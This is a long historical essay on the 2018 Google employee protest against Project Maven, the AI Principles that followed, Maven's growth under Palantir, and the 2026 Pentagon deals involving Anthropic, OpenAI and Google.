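# The 2018 Google protest against Project Maven as a precedent for AI employee activism

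## What Google employees did in 2018 and what they won

In the spring of 2018 several thousand Google employees asked the company to stop working on Project Maven, a programme the Pentagon began in April 2017 to analyse military drone footage with machine learning. About a dozen employees resigned over the work. On 1 June 2018 Google told staff that it would let the contract lapse, and on 7 June it published its AI Principles, which ruled out AI for weapons. It dropped that rule in February 2025, and in April 2026 it signed a classified deal with the Pentagon despite a new staff protest.

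The 2018 campaign is an early case of AI staff using leverage, meaning the harm employees can do to a company by leaving, refusing tasks or damaging its reputation. Reporters obtained enough internal email at the time that we can check fairly closely what the employees asked for and what they got.

### Project Maven and Google's part in it

The Pentagon's drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron) reported that Maven's first job was to automatically detect and identify vehicles and other objects in that video, in as many as 38 categories. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the programme, special operators in Somalia received the first algorithms at the end of 2017, found them useless and disconnected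 them. Even after a contractor helped the operators use the software, more than half of its detections were wrong.

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven day to day, and his backers intended from the outset to use AI to help target people and objects, not just to label video, according to *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an extract from Manson's book. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Cukor's first choice of supplier was DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. He got no response there and made no progress with Google Brain, another research group. Google Cloud, which was looking for customers, took the work. Cukor hoped to get algorithms that would recognise objects in drone video and what Manson calls "a kind of Google Earth for war", a display that would put the objects' coordinates on a map.

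In September 2017, Google signed an 18-month subcontract with ECS Federal, a Virginia company. The public did not know about it. Aileen Black, a Google defence sales executive, told colleagues by email that the terms barred press releases without mutual consent. The emails reached the press in May 2018, and The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes them at length.

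A Google spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that the company was providing programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its open-source machine learning software, for use on unclassified data, and that the system flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". The statement may have been accurate, but it left out the labour. The Pentagon was paying for people to adapt software that anyone could download. According to an internal timeline that The Intercept obtained, the Pentagon's director for Maven, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, met 50 members of the Google team in October 2017. A week later, Google staff visited Beale Air Force Base to meet the analysts who would test the product. The engineers were also working on the user interface and considering "more challenging use-cases".

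### How the protest began

Early in 2018 a group of engineers in Google's cloud division, whom colleagues called the "Group of Nine", refused to build an "air gap", a feature separate from Maven that physically isolates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed it to compete for work on classified networks, which governments use for secret work. These networks have no link to the public internet, and a supplier cannot see how its product is used on them. Amazon and Microsoft were already certified for such work, but Google was not. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reports that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard the engineers out and said the feature would be postponed, though another source said only that the group had reduced its scope. Current and former employees told Bloomberg that the boycott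 helped set off the larger protests, which is plausible, but they spoke anonymously. The feature was not very difficult to build, so Google could have given the job to someone else.

Most staff outside the cloud unit learned of Maven only in late February 2018, five months after Google had signed the contract, when word spread on an internal mailing list. Some employees were outraged that the company would help with drone surveillance, while others thought the project raised questions about machine learning that deserved debate. Gizmodo published Conger and Cameron's article on 6 March, and *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance* (Vanian, 2018) carried Google's confirmation of the work the same day. Within a week, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) wrote to remind Google that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said in January that countries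 needed to "demilitarize AI".

Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, defended the deal to staff. She assured them that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons, and said the contract was worth "only" $9 million. She and others later held sessions where speakers argued for and against Maven.

### The April letter

The employees responded with a letter to Pichai, which became public when the New York Times reported it on 4 April. The letter, which IT-Online (2018) printed, opens with the sentence "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war" and ends with requests that Google cancel Project Maven immediately and draft, publicise and enforce a clear policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology".

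The signers first argued that Greene's assurances ruled out only "a narrow set of direct applications". Google was building the technology for the military, they wrote, which could easily use it for the tasks Greene had excluded once it was delivered. Most of their remaining argument concerned Google's own interests. The contract would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent" when the public already feared biased and weaponised AI, and it would put Google in the company of Palantir, Raytheon and General Dynamics. The signers rejected the defence that Microsoft and Amazon were doing similar work, arguing that Google's history, its motto "Don't Be Evil" and its reach into the lives of billions of users set it apart. They also cited Google's own stated commitment never to jeopardise its users' trust.

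The moral claim is a single sentence: "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." It is aimed at the defence that Google only supplies a tool and the customer decides how to use it. A manager could reject that claim and still worry about the points on reputation and hiring, which required no view on drone warfare. In *Students Pledge to Refrain from Interviewing with Google*, a petition hosted by MoveOn, students promised not to interview with the company until it had left Maven and renounced military technology. This was some sign that the hiring worry was real, though a pledge is weak evidence of lost hires.

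Accounts of the letter give different numbers of signatures, mostly because people kept signing. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) counted more than 3,100, including dozens of senior engineers, in the Times report of 4 April, *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. The figure was nearly 4,000 by mid-May, and by 1 June Bloomberg was reporting more than 4,000. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's page *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) is dated 4 April, which seems too early for that figure, but the date is most likely the letter's and the headline was written later. Bloomberg estimated that the petition had the support of roughly 5 per cent of Google's full-time staff at its height.

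In reply, a Google spokesman repeated that the company's part in Maven was non-offensive and intended to save lives. He gave no indication that Google would reconsider, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018).

### Resignations and outside support

In May Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning, for reasons that went beyond drones (Gizmodo Australia, 2018). Some believed that humans, not algorithms, should do potentially lethal work, or that Google should do no military work at all. Others complained that executives had become less open and had stopped listening. Managers had told staff to expect an update on an ethics policy within weeks, but staff had been waiting since March and were still waiting. One departing employee had realised they could no longer recommend Google in good faith as a place to work. Another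 said that leaving was "the strongest possible statement I could take against this".

These were the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision, though few employees resigned. The Times reported a handful and Bloomberg at least a dozen. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) gives "dozens", a figure that no other report supports. Gizmodo pointed out that if Google was supplying only open-source software, the military could keep using it after Google left, which weakened the employees' position.

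Academics released an open letter of support on the day of that report. It started with more than 90 signatures. Within days it had more than 700, according to Peter Asaro, who helped write it, in *Google's march to the business of war must be stopped*, and by 25 June it had 1,179. The signers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford. The *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), spells out the danger to people on the ground, which the employees had mostly left implicit. It warns that Maven would draw Google into targeted killing, including strikes on people the military selects by their pattern of behaviour without knowing who they are.

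The academics also predicted that as commanders came to trust the object recognition, they would be tempted to reduce human review and then drop it. The Pentagon already planned to put image analysis on board drones, including armed ones. From there, the academics said, it was "just a short step" to an autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. At the time, the system could not yet reliably find a vehicle. Manson's later reporting supports part of the prediction. She told Hendrix that the Maven team was trying from the beginning to put AI on drones and perhaps missiles, and that the campaigners' concerns were "well-founded". The academics asked Google to end the contract, to keep users' personal data out of military operations, and to support a ban on autonomous weapons.

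### The leaked emails and the decision of 1 June

On 31 May The Intercept published the executives' emails from the previous September, which did not match the $9 million figure Greene had given staff. Black had put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million for Google over 18 months, and expected the programme's budget to grow to $250 million a year. She described Maven as "directly related" to a larger contract, which The Intercept took to be the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon was also "really fast tracking" Google's security certification, which she called "priceless". The Maven fee was trivial for a company with revenue of $110 billion, but Google stood to lose access to the later contracts.

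The emails also show that executives foresaw the trouble. Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist at Google Cloud, warned that the deal was "red meat to the media" and worried about a story that Google was "secretly building AI weapons". Black thought the news would get out eventually and asked whether it would be better to release it on Google's own terms, but Google never did.

The next morning Greene told her division that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", according to Bloomberg's *Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash* (2018). Three people told Gizmodo that Greene said at the meeting that the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that Google had taken on Maven when it was pursuing military work more aggressively. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) excerpts Gizmodo's account. The account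 is second-hand, but it has a senior executive attributing the decision to the protest and its publicity. A week later Greene admitted to staff in an email that the $9 million figure had been wrong. She said she had not corrected it sooner because the correction would have leaked and started another round of press.

The employees had asked Google to cancel the contract immediately, but it did not. Greene (2018) wrote in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud* that "Google Cloud honors its contracts." Google kept working on Maven until the contract ran out in 2019, and Kraus notes that its algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan up to that point. In an email that The Intercept (2019) obtained, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud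 computing service. Maven later grew without Google.

### What the AI Principles ruled out

The second demand was for a policy, and Pichai published one on 7 June 2018. It consisted of seven general objectives, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias, followed by a list under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue". In that list Google undertook not to design or deploy AI in four areas:

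1. Technologies that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm".
2. Weapons, and any other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury".
3. Surveillance technologies that breach "internationally accepted norms".
4. Anything built for a purpose that conflicts with "widely accepted principles" of human rights and international law.

The first is not really a prohibition, because its second sentence lets Google proceed despite a material risk of harm if Google itself believes the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. The third and fourth depend on norms and principles that Google did not specify. Kelleher observed at the time that the United States was rewriting many international norms.

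The second item carried the weapons pledge, and its scope depends largely on the word "principal". The pledge plainly rules out a missile guidance system. But the principal purpose of software that labels vehicles in drone video is to read images, even if an officer then uses the labels to choose what to strike. Whether that software "directly" facilitates injury depends on how many human steps one is willing to count between the label and the missile. Google had described Maven as non-offensive from the start, so on the company's own description the contract that set off the protest could have passed the test. So could work on logistics, intelligence databases and mapping displays. Another passage made room for general tools by saying that Google would consider whether it was supplying general-purpose technology or a custom solution when it judged a use. Walker's 2019 email shows how this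 worked in practice. He told staff that Google's internal ethics review had approved Maven's new contractor as a cloud customer.

Pichai stated openly, directly under the four exclusions, that Google would "continue our work with governments and the military in many other areas". He named cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Google was still pursuing other Pentagon cloud contracts that month.

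The employees had asked for much more in their letter. "Warfare technology" covers surveillance, targeting support and perhaps logistics, while Google excluded weapons and closely related technologies. The employees also wanted the company to enforce the rule and apply it to contractors, whom the list of exclusions does not mention. Google set up internal review teams, but the text included no outside check and did not address the academics' request that Google support a ban on autonomous weapons.

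Still, the employees had won a written policy that had not existed in March. AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) described the standards as more precise than the general principles other technology firms had agreed to, and Greene acknowledged that Google would now forgo certain kinds of government contract. The widest gap between the employees' letter and the policy was over permanence. The letter used the word "ever", while the list of exclusions in Google's *AI Principles*, the standalone edition of the text, ends with a warning that it "may evolve". Google deleted the weapons and surveillance language on 4 February 2025, according to a U.S. Senate letter (2025) of complaint to Pichai.

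## Whether the protest did good

Google kept its weapons pledge for less than seven years, and observers still disagree about whether the protest achieved anything worthwhile. Some credit it with keeping a leading AI company away from military work when the Pentagon badly wanted its help. Others note that Maven grew large without Google. Many people in and around the Pentagon think the employees were wrong to make their demand, regardless of the outcome.

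### What Google gave up

The main evidence that the protest worked is what Google did next. C4ISRNet's *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative* (2018) credited the pressure inside the company with "multiple tangible changes", meaning the decision on Maven and the AI Principles. It also said that efforts to persuade the rest of the industry to refuse Pentagon work had stalled.

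Google made a bigger sacrifice in October 2018, when it withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, the $10 billion cloud contract that its sales executive had linked to Maven. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles, and that it lacked government certifications that parts of the contract required. The employees can claim some credit for both reasons, since the Group of Nine had refused to build a feature that Google needed for classified work. But Google may also have expected to lose. By July 2019 the finalists were Amazon and Microsoft, according to *Lawmakers to Trump* (Superville and O'Brien, 2019).

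Losing Google was a setback for the Pentagon. The Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley* drew on internal documents and interviews with senior officials to describe a department "reeling from being spurned by a tech giant" and struggling to find a plan for winning engineers over. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some officials still distrusted Google because of what happened in 2018, though the Pentagon signed its classified deal with the company a month later.

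The backlash also made Google wary of defence projects in general, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). This wariness faded fairly quickly. In November 2019 Kent Walker told a conference that Google was "eager to do more" for the Pentagon (Defense One, *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department*, 2019). Google was already working with the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center on cybersecurity, healthcare and business automation, and was seeking the certifications it needed to host classified data. Walker did not say that Google would return to Maven.

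The Pentagon cancelled the JEDI cloud contract in 2021 and divided its replacement among several companies. Google won a share of the $9 billion replacement in December 2022, according to The Next Web. So Google lost about four years in the Pentagon's main cloud programme, but it never stopped working for the military.

The 2018 rules may still have some influence on which work Google takes on. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled, autonomous drone swarms. Its proposal succeeded, but Google withdrew on 11 February 2026 after an internal ethics review. By then it had deleted the weapons pledge. Nobody outside Google can say how much the protest influenced the review, but Google first set up such reviews in 2018 to apply the AI Principles.

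### Maven after Google

Kraus doubts that the protest mattered much to the war effort. He points out that Google's work reached the battlefield anyway, and that Microsoft and Amazon willingly took Google's place. The history mostly supports his view, although the Pentagon did have some trouble replacing Google.

Maven was already spreading during the protest. In 2018 it reached more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, and its algorithms were analysing text, photos and security-camera footage as well as drone video. When Google's contract ended in 2019, the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms, and another company maintained them. Early in 2020, Apple bought that company and immediately stopped its Maven work, as the employees had asked Google to do, but the project continued.

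Once Google decided not to renew its contract, Cukor needed someone else to build his map display. He called Palantir, a data analytics company whose software he had helped bring to Afghanistan in 2011. Manson explains in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that he wanted officers to be able to click a white dot on the map and get its coordinates. She told Hendrix that Palantir was reluctant at first because it wanted to analyse the data, not just build an interface. Over the next six months, Palantir developed a pilot in competition with other companies. Some people accused Cukor of favouring Palantir, which he strongly disputes.

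The pilot became Maven Smart System, which is what most people now mean by "Maven". Palantir's business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down, but one member of the Maven team said the project "brought Palantir back to life". Google's exit therefore helped a company whose leaders had far fewer qualms about war.

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the platform for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps used it to pass the locations of possible targets to the Ukrainians, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. Every branch of the US military now uses it. NATO acquired its own version in the spring of 2025, and by October ten member states were seeking to use it for their own forces, according to Manson.

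The contracts also grew far beyond Google's original $15 million. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its Maven Smart System contract from $480 million to $1.3 billion through 2029. Google executives' 2017 forecast of $250 million a year matches the sum that congressional negotiators agreed on for Maven in the 2021 fiscal year.

An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven, told Manson that computer vision raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that adding large language models raised it to 5,000. These are the official's estimates of capacity, and outsiders cannot check them.

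In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about 7,800 by late March and more than 12,000 by early April. Manson has established that they used Maven Smart System, along with Anthropic's model Claude, but she cautioned Hendrix that the totals were not necessarily due to AI. She also pointed out that the United States had not yet achieved its stated aims in Iran, despite striking so many targets.

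Human review shrank under Palantir, as the academics who supported the Google employees had feared. In 2023 and 2024 Manson studied a targeting process in which humans took part at six points. Computers were replacing humans at three of those points, and at another the human was becoming a supervisor. A human still made the final decision to strike. One officer used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession.

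Most of this history comes from one reporter, Manson. She conducted more than 200 interviews for her book, according to W. W. Norton's *Project Maven* (2026), but Kraus notes that readers may wonder whether her military sources sometimes gave her a selective account.

The protest did some harm to the programme. Kraus calls the loss of Google a major setback, and Cukor had pursued Google because he saw it as the "global A team". But if Palantir needed only six months for a pilot, the delay to the display was probably short. The delay to the algorithms is harder to estimate.

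Maven also became harder for the public to monitor. Its budget is classified, and for years the Pentagon has exempted it from reporters' freedom of information requests. The exemption began not long after the controversy at Google, though the timing alone does not show that the protest caused it.

### The case against the employees

Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary who had approved Maven, said at the time that Google's withdrawal could put Americans at risk. According to Roll Call's *Google looks past Project Maven to work anew with the Pentagon* (2019), several top officials also attacked Google for leaving Maven while it continued its work in China.

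Jack Shanahan, the general who directed Maven, was milder. He said the Pentagon had been "very pleased" with Google's work but "lost the narrative very quickly" because critics labelled Maven a weapons programme, although, he said, it was not aimed at developing a weapon. That description now looks doubtful, given Manson's reporting on the leaders' plans for targeting. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps early in the Ukraine war, later agreed wholeheartedly that Maven was a weapons system.

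The more general objection is that employees who deny the military a tool because they dislike the policy are taking over a decision that belongs to the public. Voters elect the president and Congress, who set defence policy and answer for it at the next election. Google's engineers were not elected, and only about 5 per cent of the company's full-time staff supported the petition.

*A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026) reports that the Pentagon took a similar position in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, arguing that private companies should not try to control how the military operated. National Review makes a more partisan version of the complaint, arguing that Google "caved" to "social-justice-minded employees". It calls this one of the first highly publicised cases of a major American company conforming to its employees' progressive politics.

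The protesters reply that refusing to do the work themselves does not prevent the state from having it done. They asked their own employer to stop, and the Pentagon remained free to hire someone else, which it did. Maven's growth under Palantir is the best evidence for this reply, though it also weakens the claim that the protest worked. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told the reporter Beatrice Nolan that people working on general-purpose technology did not necessarily expect to end up working for a defence contractor.

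This reply applies better to resignation than to the April letter. The signers asked that Google never build warfare technology, which would also have kept colleagues who had no objection to the work from doing it. But the decision was Google's, and a company is free to turn down a contract.

The argument from democracy also assumes that the public can see what its government is doing, but the public did not know of Google's contract until the press reported it. Experts who spoke to Metz in 2026 thought Congress should pass firmer laws on military AI. Such laws would make it easier to tell a company that elected officials had already settled the question.

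### Whether better software would have saved lives

Maven's supporters also argue that the protest may have led to deaths, because better intelligence spares civilians. Cukor used to give some of the companies writing algorithms a book about efforts to rescue Yazidi women whom ISIS had abducted. He believed that better intelligence from AI might have made an American rescue possible. Another key member of the team, who had seen US forces fire on their own side in 2011, told Manson that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot".

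The most serious charge against the protest came from a member of the Maven team, after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul during the American withdrawal in August 2021. Maven had no part in the strike, but he wrote on LinkedIn that the ten "would have been alive" if the effort to put AI on drone video "had not been delayed", and he blamed Google's resistance for the delay.

This is right only if the protest held the software back and the software would otherwise have been running on that drone's video. The software would also have had to show the analysts something they had missed, and the officers would have had to call off the strike because of it. The software could sometimes detect what people missed. During a raid in Somalia, an algorithm spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed.

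But more than half of Maven's detections were wrong at that stage. The figure dates from the programme's early years, not from 2021, so it is not conclusive on its own. But Manson told Hendrix that the software remained "extremely shonky for years after that". When the war in Ukraine began, six months after the Kabul strike, the AI still "wasn't very good" and could not handle snow or tanks, she says in Bateman and Manson. Afghanistan was a more familiar setting, but even an accurate detector would only have labelled a vehicle and the people near it. It would not have shown the officers whether the driver was a militant.

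It is also doubtful that the protest caused the delay. Google's algorithms kept running in Afghanistan until 2019, and Apple ended the next company's work on them. The team member's claim could be true, but it depends on a series of guesses.

One Google engineer who had opposed the contract told Manson, "People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how." Kraus thinks this is easy to answer, since software can quickly spot civilians whom people might miss. But he accepts that the overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear, because more efficient targeting could lead commanders to order more strikes, including in places where civilians are at risk.

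### Which aim to judge it by

Much of this disagreement stems from different views of what the protest was for. Employees who wanted to keep their own work out of war largely succeeded, either by resigning or because Google let the contract end. Companies later made this easier by letting staff who objected to government work move to other parts of the business. This works better for a separate product like Maven than for a general model like Gemini, because anyone who improves Gemini may also be improving what the military uses. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan in 2026 that "the things I've pushed to improve" might now help to harm people.

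The protest did not stop the programme. The Pentagon's latest budget request includes $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control, the kind of work Maven pioneered. Employees at one supplier could have stopped Maven only if other suppliers had also refused the work, which would have required an industry-wide norm.

Surveys from the period suggest that AI professionals might have supported a norm against autonomous weapons, but that the employees' wider ban on "warfare technology" would have divided them. Zhang and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences and found that they overwhelmingly opposed AI researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons but objected much less to other military uses, especially logistics. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, surveyed 160 AI professionals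 in American industry for a 2020 report and found that most felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects. Both surveys predate ChatGPT and the companies' recent rush into defence, so they are poor guides to opinion now.

Even the narrower rule has not taken hold. The academics wanted an international treaty, but after more than a decade, diplomats at the United Nations have not agreed on a definition of autonomy. Manson told Hendrix that Anthropic, which in 2026 refused to drop its limit on autonomous weapons, had applied to join the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) cites records The Intercept sued to obtain, which show OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all working closely with the military. Of the large technology companies Manson discusses, only Apple has refused such work.

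## Why Google gave way in 2018 and not in 2026

Protests at Google kept growing after the Maven decision. On 1 November 2018 about 20,000 employees, by the organisers' count, walked out of offices around the world over the company's handling of sexual harassment. A week later Google stopped requiring employees to take harassment claims to private arbitration. But over the next few years management became much less tolerant of organising, and the company rebuilt its military business. Both changes were well under way when the Pentagon asked for Google's AI on classified networks in 2026.

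### From the walkout to the end of the weapons pledge

In April 2019 two organisers of the walkout, Claire Stapleton and Meredith Whittaker, told colleagues that Google had retaliated by cutting back their roles. Google denied this. Both had left by the end of July. In August Google issued new guidelines asking staff to avoid disruptive political arguments at work. In November it fired four employees who had been active in protests. Google said the four had broken its data security rules, while the employees said they were being punished for organising. The US labour board later accused Google of unlawfully monitoring and dismissing some of its activists.

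The next large dispute was over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon have supplied cloud services to the Israeli government since 2021. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the terms forbid either company to shut down its services or deny them to particular government bodies. Even if employees had persuaded Google to pull out partway, it would have had to break the contract. Google has said that the work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks.

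In 2018 executives answered the Maven petition by holding debates. In April 2024, after employees held sit-ins at Google offices over Nimbus, the company fired more than two dozen people. Pichai then told staff not to use the workplace to fight over disruptive issues. The two cases are not quite alike, because an office sit-in is more disruptive than a petition, but anyone thinking of organising at Google after 2024 knew they could be fired for it.

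Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the post announcing the change, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. The post also argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on national security. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the decision.

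Hassabis later said that the principles had not changed, but he is wrong about weapons, which mattered most to the protesters. The 2018 text ruled out weapons separately, however large the benefits, whereas Google can now weigh up a weapons contract like any other. His claim is closer to the truth for general harm, because Google still says it will go ahead only where the benefits substantially outweigh the harms, and it applied much the same test in 2018.

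The new business followed quickly. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that runs on Google's Gemini models, and in March 2026 Google supplied Gemini agents for the Pentagon's three million staff to use on unclassified systems.

### Anthropic refuses and OpenAI signs

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept "any lawful use" terms. These let the government use a model for anything legal, with no further binding limits from the company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted to keep two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon gave it until 27 February to drop them.

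Anthropic refused, and the Trump administration labelled it a supply-chain risk, a designation that bars a company's products from military contracts. The Pentagon told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months.

Anthropic sued, with mixed results. In August a federal judge in California found the designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different rule. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon believed its contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

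Google made its decision in April, before either ruling. Its executives could see the government trying to cut a competitor out of military work, although the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's models during the lawsuit, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the move against Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits. The contract excerpt in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows "all lawful purposes". It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI relied more on its technical arrangements. It would run the model in the cloud, keep control of its safety filters, and have security-cleared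 engineers working alongside the Pentagon.

OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon met a hostile reaction inside and outside the company. Many OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote publicly that he did not think the deal "was worth it". Claude topped Apple's App Store charts for the first time, which suggested that customers were switching, according to Nolan (2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). By Monday 2 March, Altman was telling staff that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI had published new wording.

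Under the new terms, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons", though the word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that the Pentagon can describe as incidental. The terms also cover personal data that the government buys from brokers, such as location records, which the first version did not. The Pentagon's intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement to use the service. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, called the new terms "a significant improvement" on surveillance but pointed out that they did nothing about autonomous weapons. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's shifting explanations had only raised more doubts.

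OpenAI presented the wording as already part of its agreement, but sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the two sides had not yet formally signed it. If they did sign it, the protest changed a military contract within days, which Google's employees did not manage in 2018, though OpenAI kept the contract. OpenAI was also under pressure because it was losing customers, and nobody has separated that effect from the effect of the staff protest.

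### Google's classified deal

In February, more than 100 Google employees who saw the company's deal coming urged Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose any military agreement that allowed domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. One Google DeepMind researcher said senior managers had repeatedly told staff Google would not give in to the Pentagon, according to Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*.

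On Monday 27 April about 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. They included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, and two-thirds of the signers agreed to be named. They argued that on a classified network Google cannot see users' prompts, its model's responses or what users do with those responses. Harmful uses could therefore happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", and Google would have to trust the Pentagon to follow any limits it negotiated.

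The organisers said Google had proposed limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They considered the limits unenforceable, partly because the Pentagon's policy stops outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems.

OpenAI claims to have a partial answer to this argument. It says its cloud filters and security-cleared staff let it check for itself that the Pentagon keeps to the limits. Press accounts of Google's deal mention no similar arrangement.

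Google signed at 4 p.m. the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The letter almost certainly came too late to influence the terms, though the February petition had notified management of the objections two months earlier. Employees learned of the deal from news stories shared in group chats.

The contract permits "any lawful government purpose". According to Transformer, it adds that the Pentagon "should not" use the model for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight". It also denies Google any right to veto lawful operational decisions.

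Lawyers who commented on the reported wording thought the limits were close to worthless. Bullock said that because the clause uses "should not" rather than "shall not", the Pentagon could ignore it without breaching the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, said that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to be involved between identifying a target and the order to fire, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

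Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Bullock read this as a duty to remove any safeguard that blocked a lawful use, which would make the deal weaker than OpenAI's. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, and that other clauses might undo the protections in the published part.

The next day Kent Walker, now Alphabet's president of global affairs, wrote in a memo to staff that "we have proudly worked with defence departments since Google's earliest days". He wrote that Google would support military uses "in line with the approaches of other major AI labs", and that governments could already run open-source AI on their own systems, according to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*. Google made a similar point about its open-source software during the Maven dispute, but this time the Pentagon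 was getting Google's own commercial models.

By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, according to a researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously. The opponents shifted to asking for more transparency and better oversight. Google has not withdrawn, and in October a DeepMind engineer resigned over the company's military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

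### What had changed since 2018

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports its revenue and headcount, so the money and the signatures can be compared between 2018 and 2026.

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract value | $15 million over 18 months | Extension of a $200 million contract |
| Alphabet's annual revenue | $110 billion (2017) | $350 billion (2024) |
| Signatures | About 4,000 | About 600, later about 1,000 |
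| Alphabet's employees | 85,050 (March 2018) | 183,323 (December 2024) |
| Signatures divided by employees | 4.7 per cent | 0.3 per cent, later 0.5 per cent |

Both contracts were tiny for Google. Maven brought in about $10 million a year, or 0.01 per cent of revenue. If the Pentagon spent the second contract's entire $200 million in one year, that would be 0.06 per cent. Contract size therefore does not explain why Google gave up the first and signed the second.

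The military business Google could win later is much larger than it was in 2018. The JEDI cloud contract was worth $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group alone. Google will compete for only some of this, and no leaked emails have yet shown how its executives valued the opportunity in 2026.

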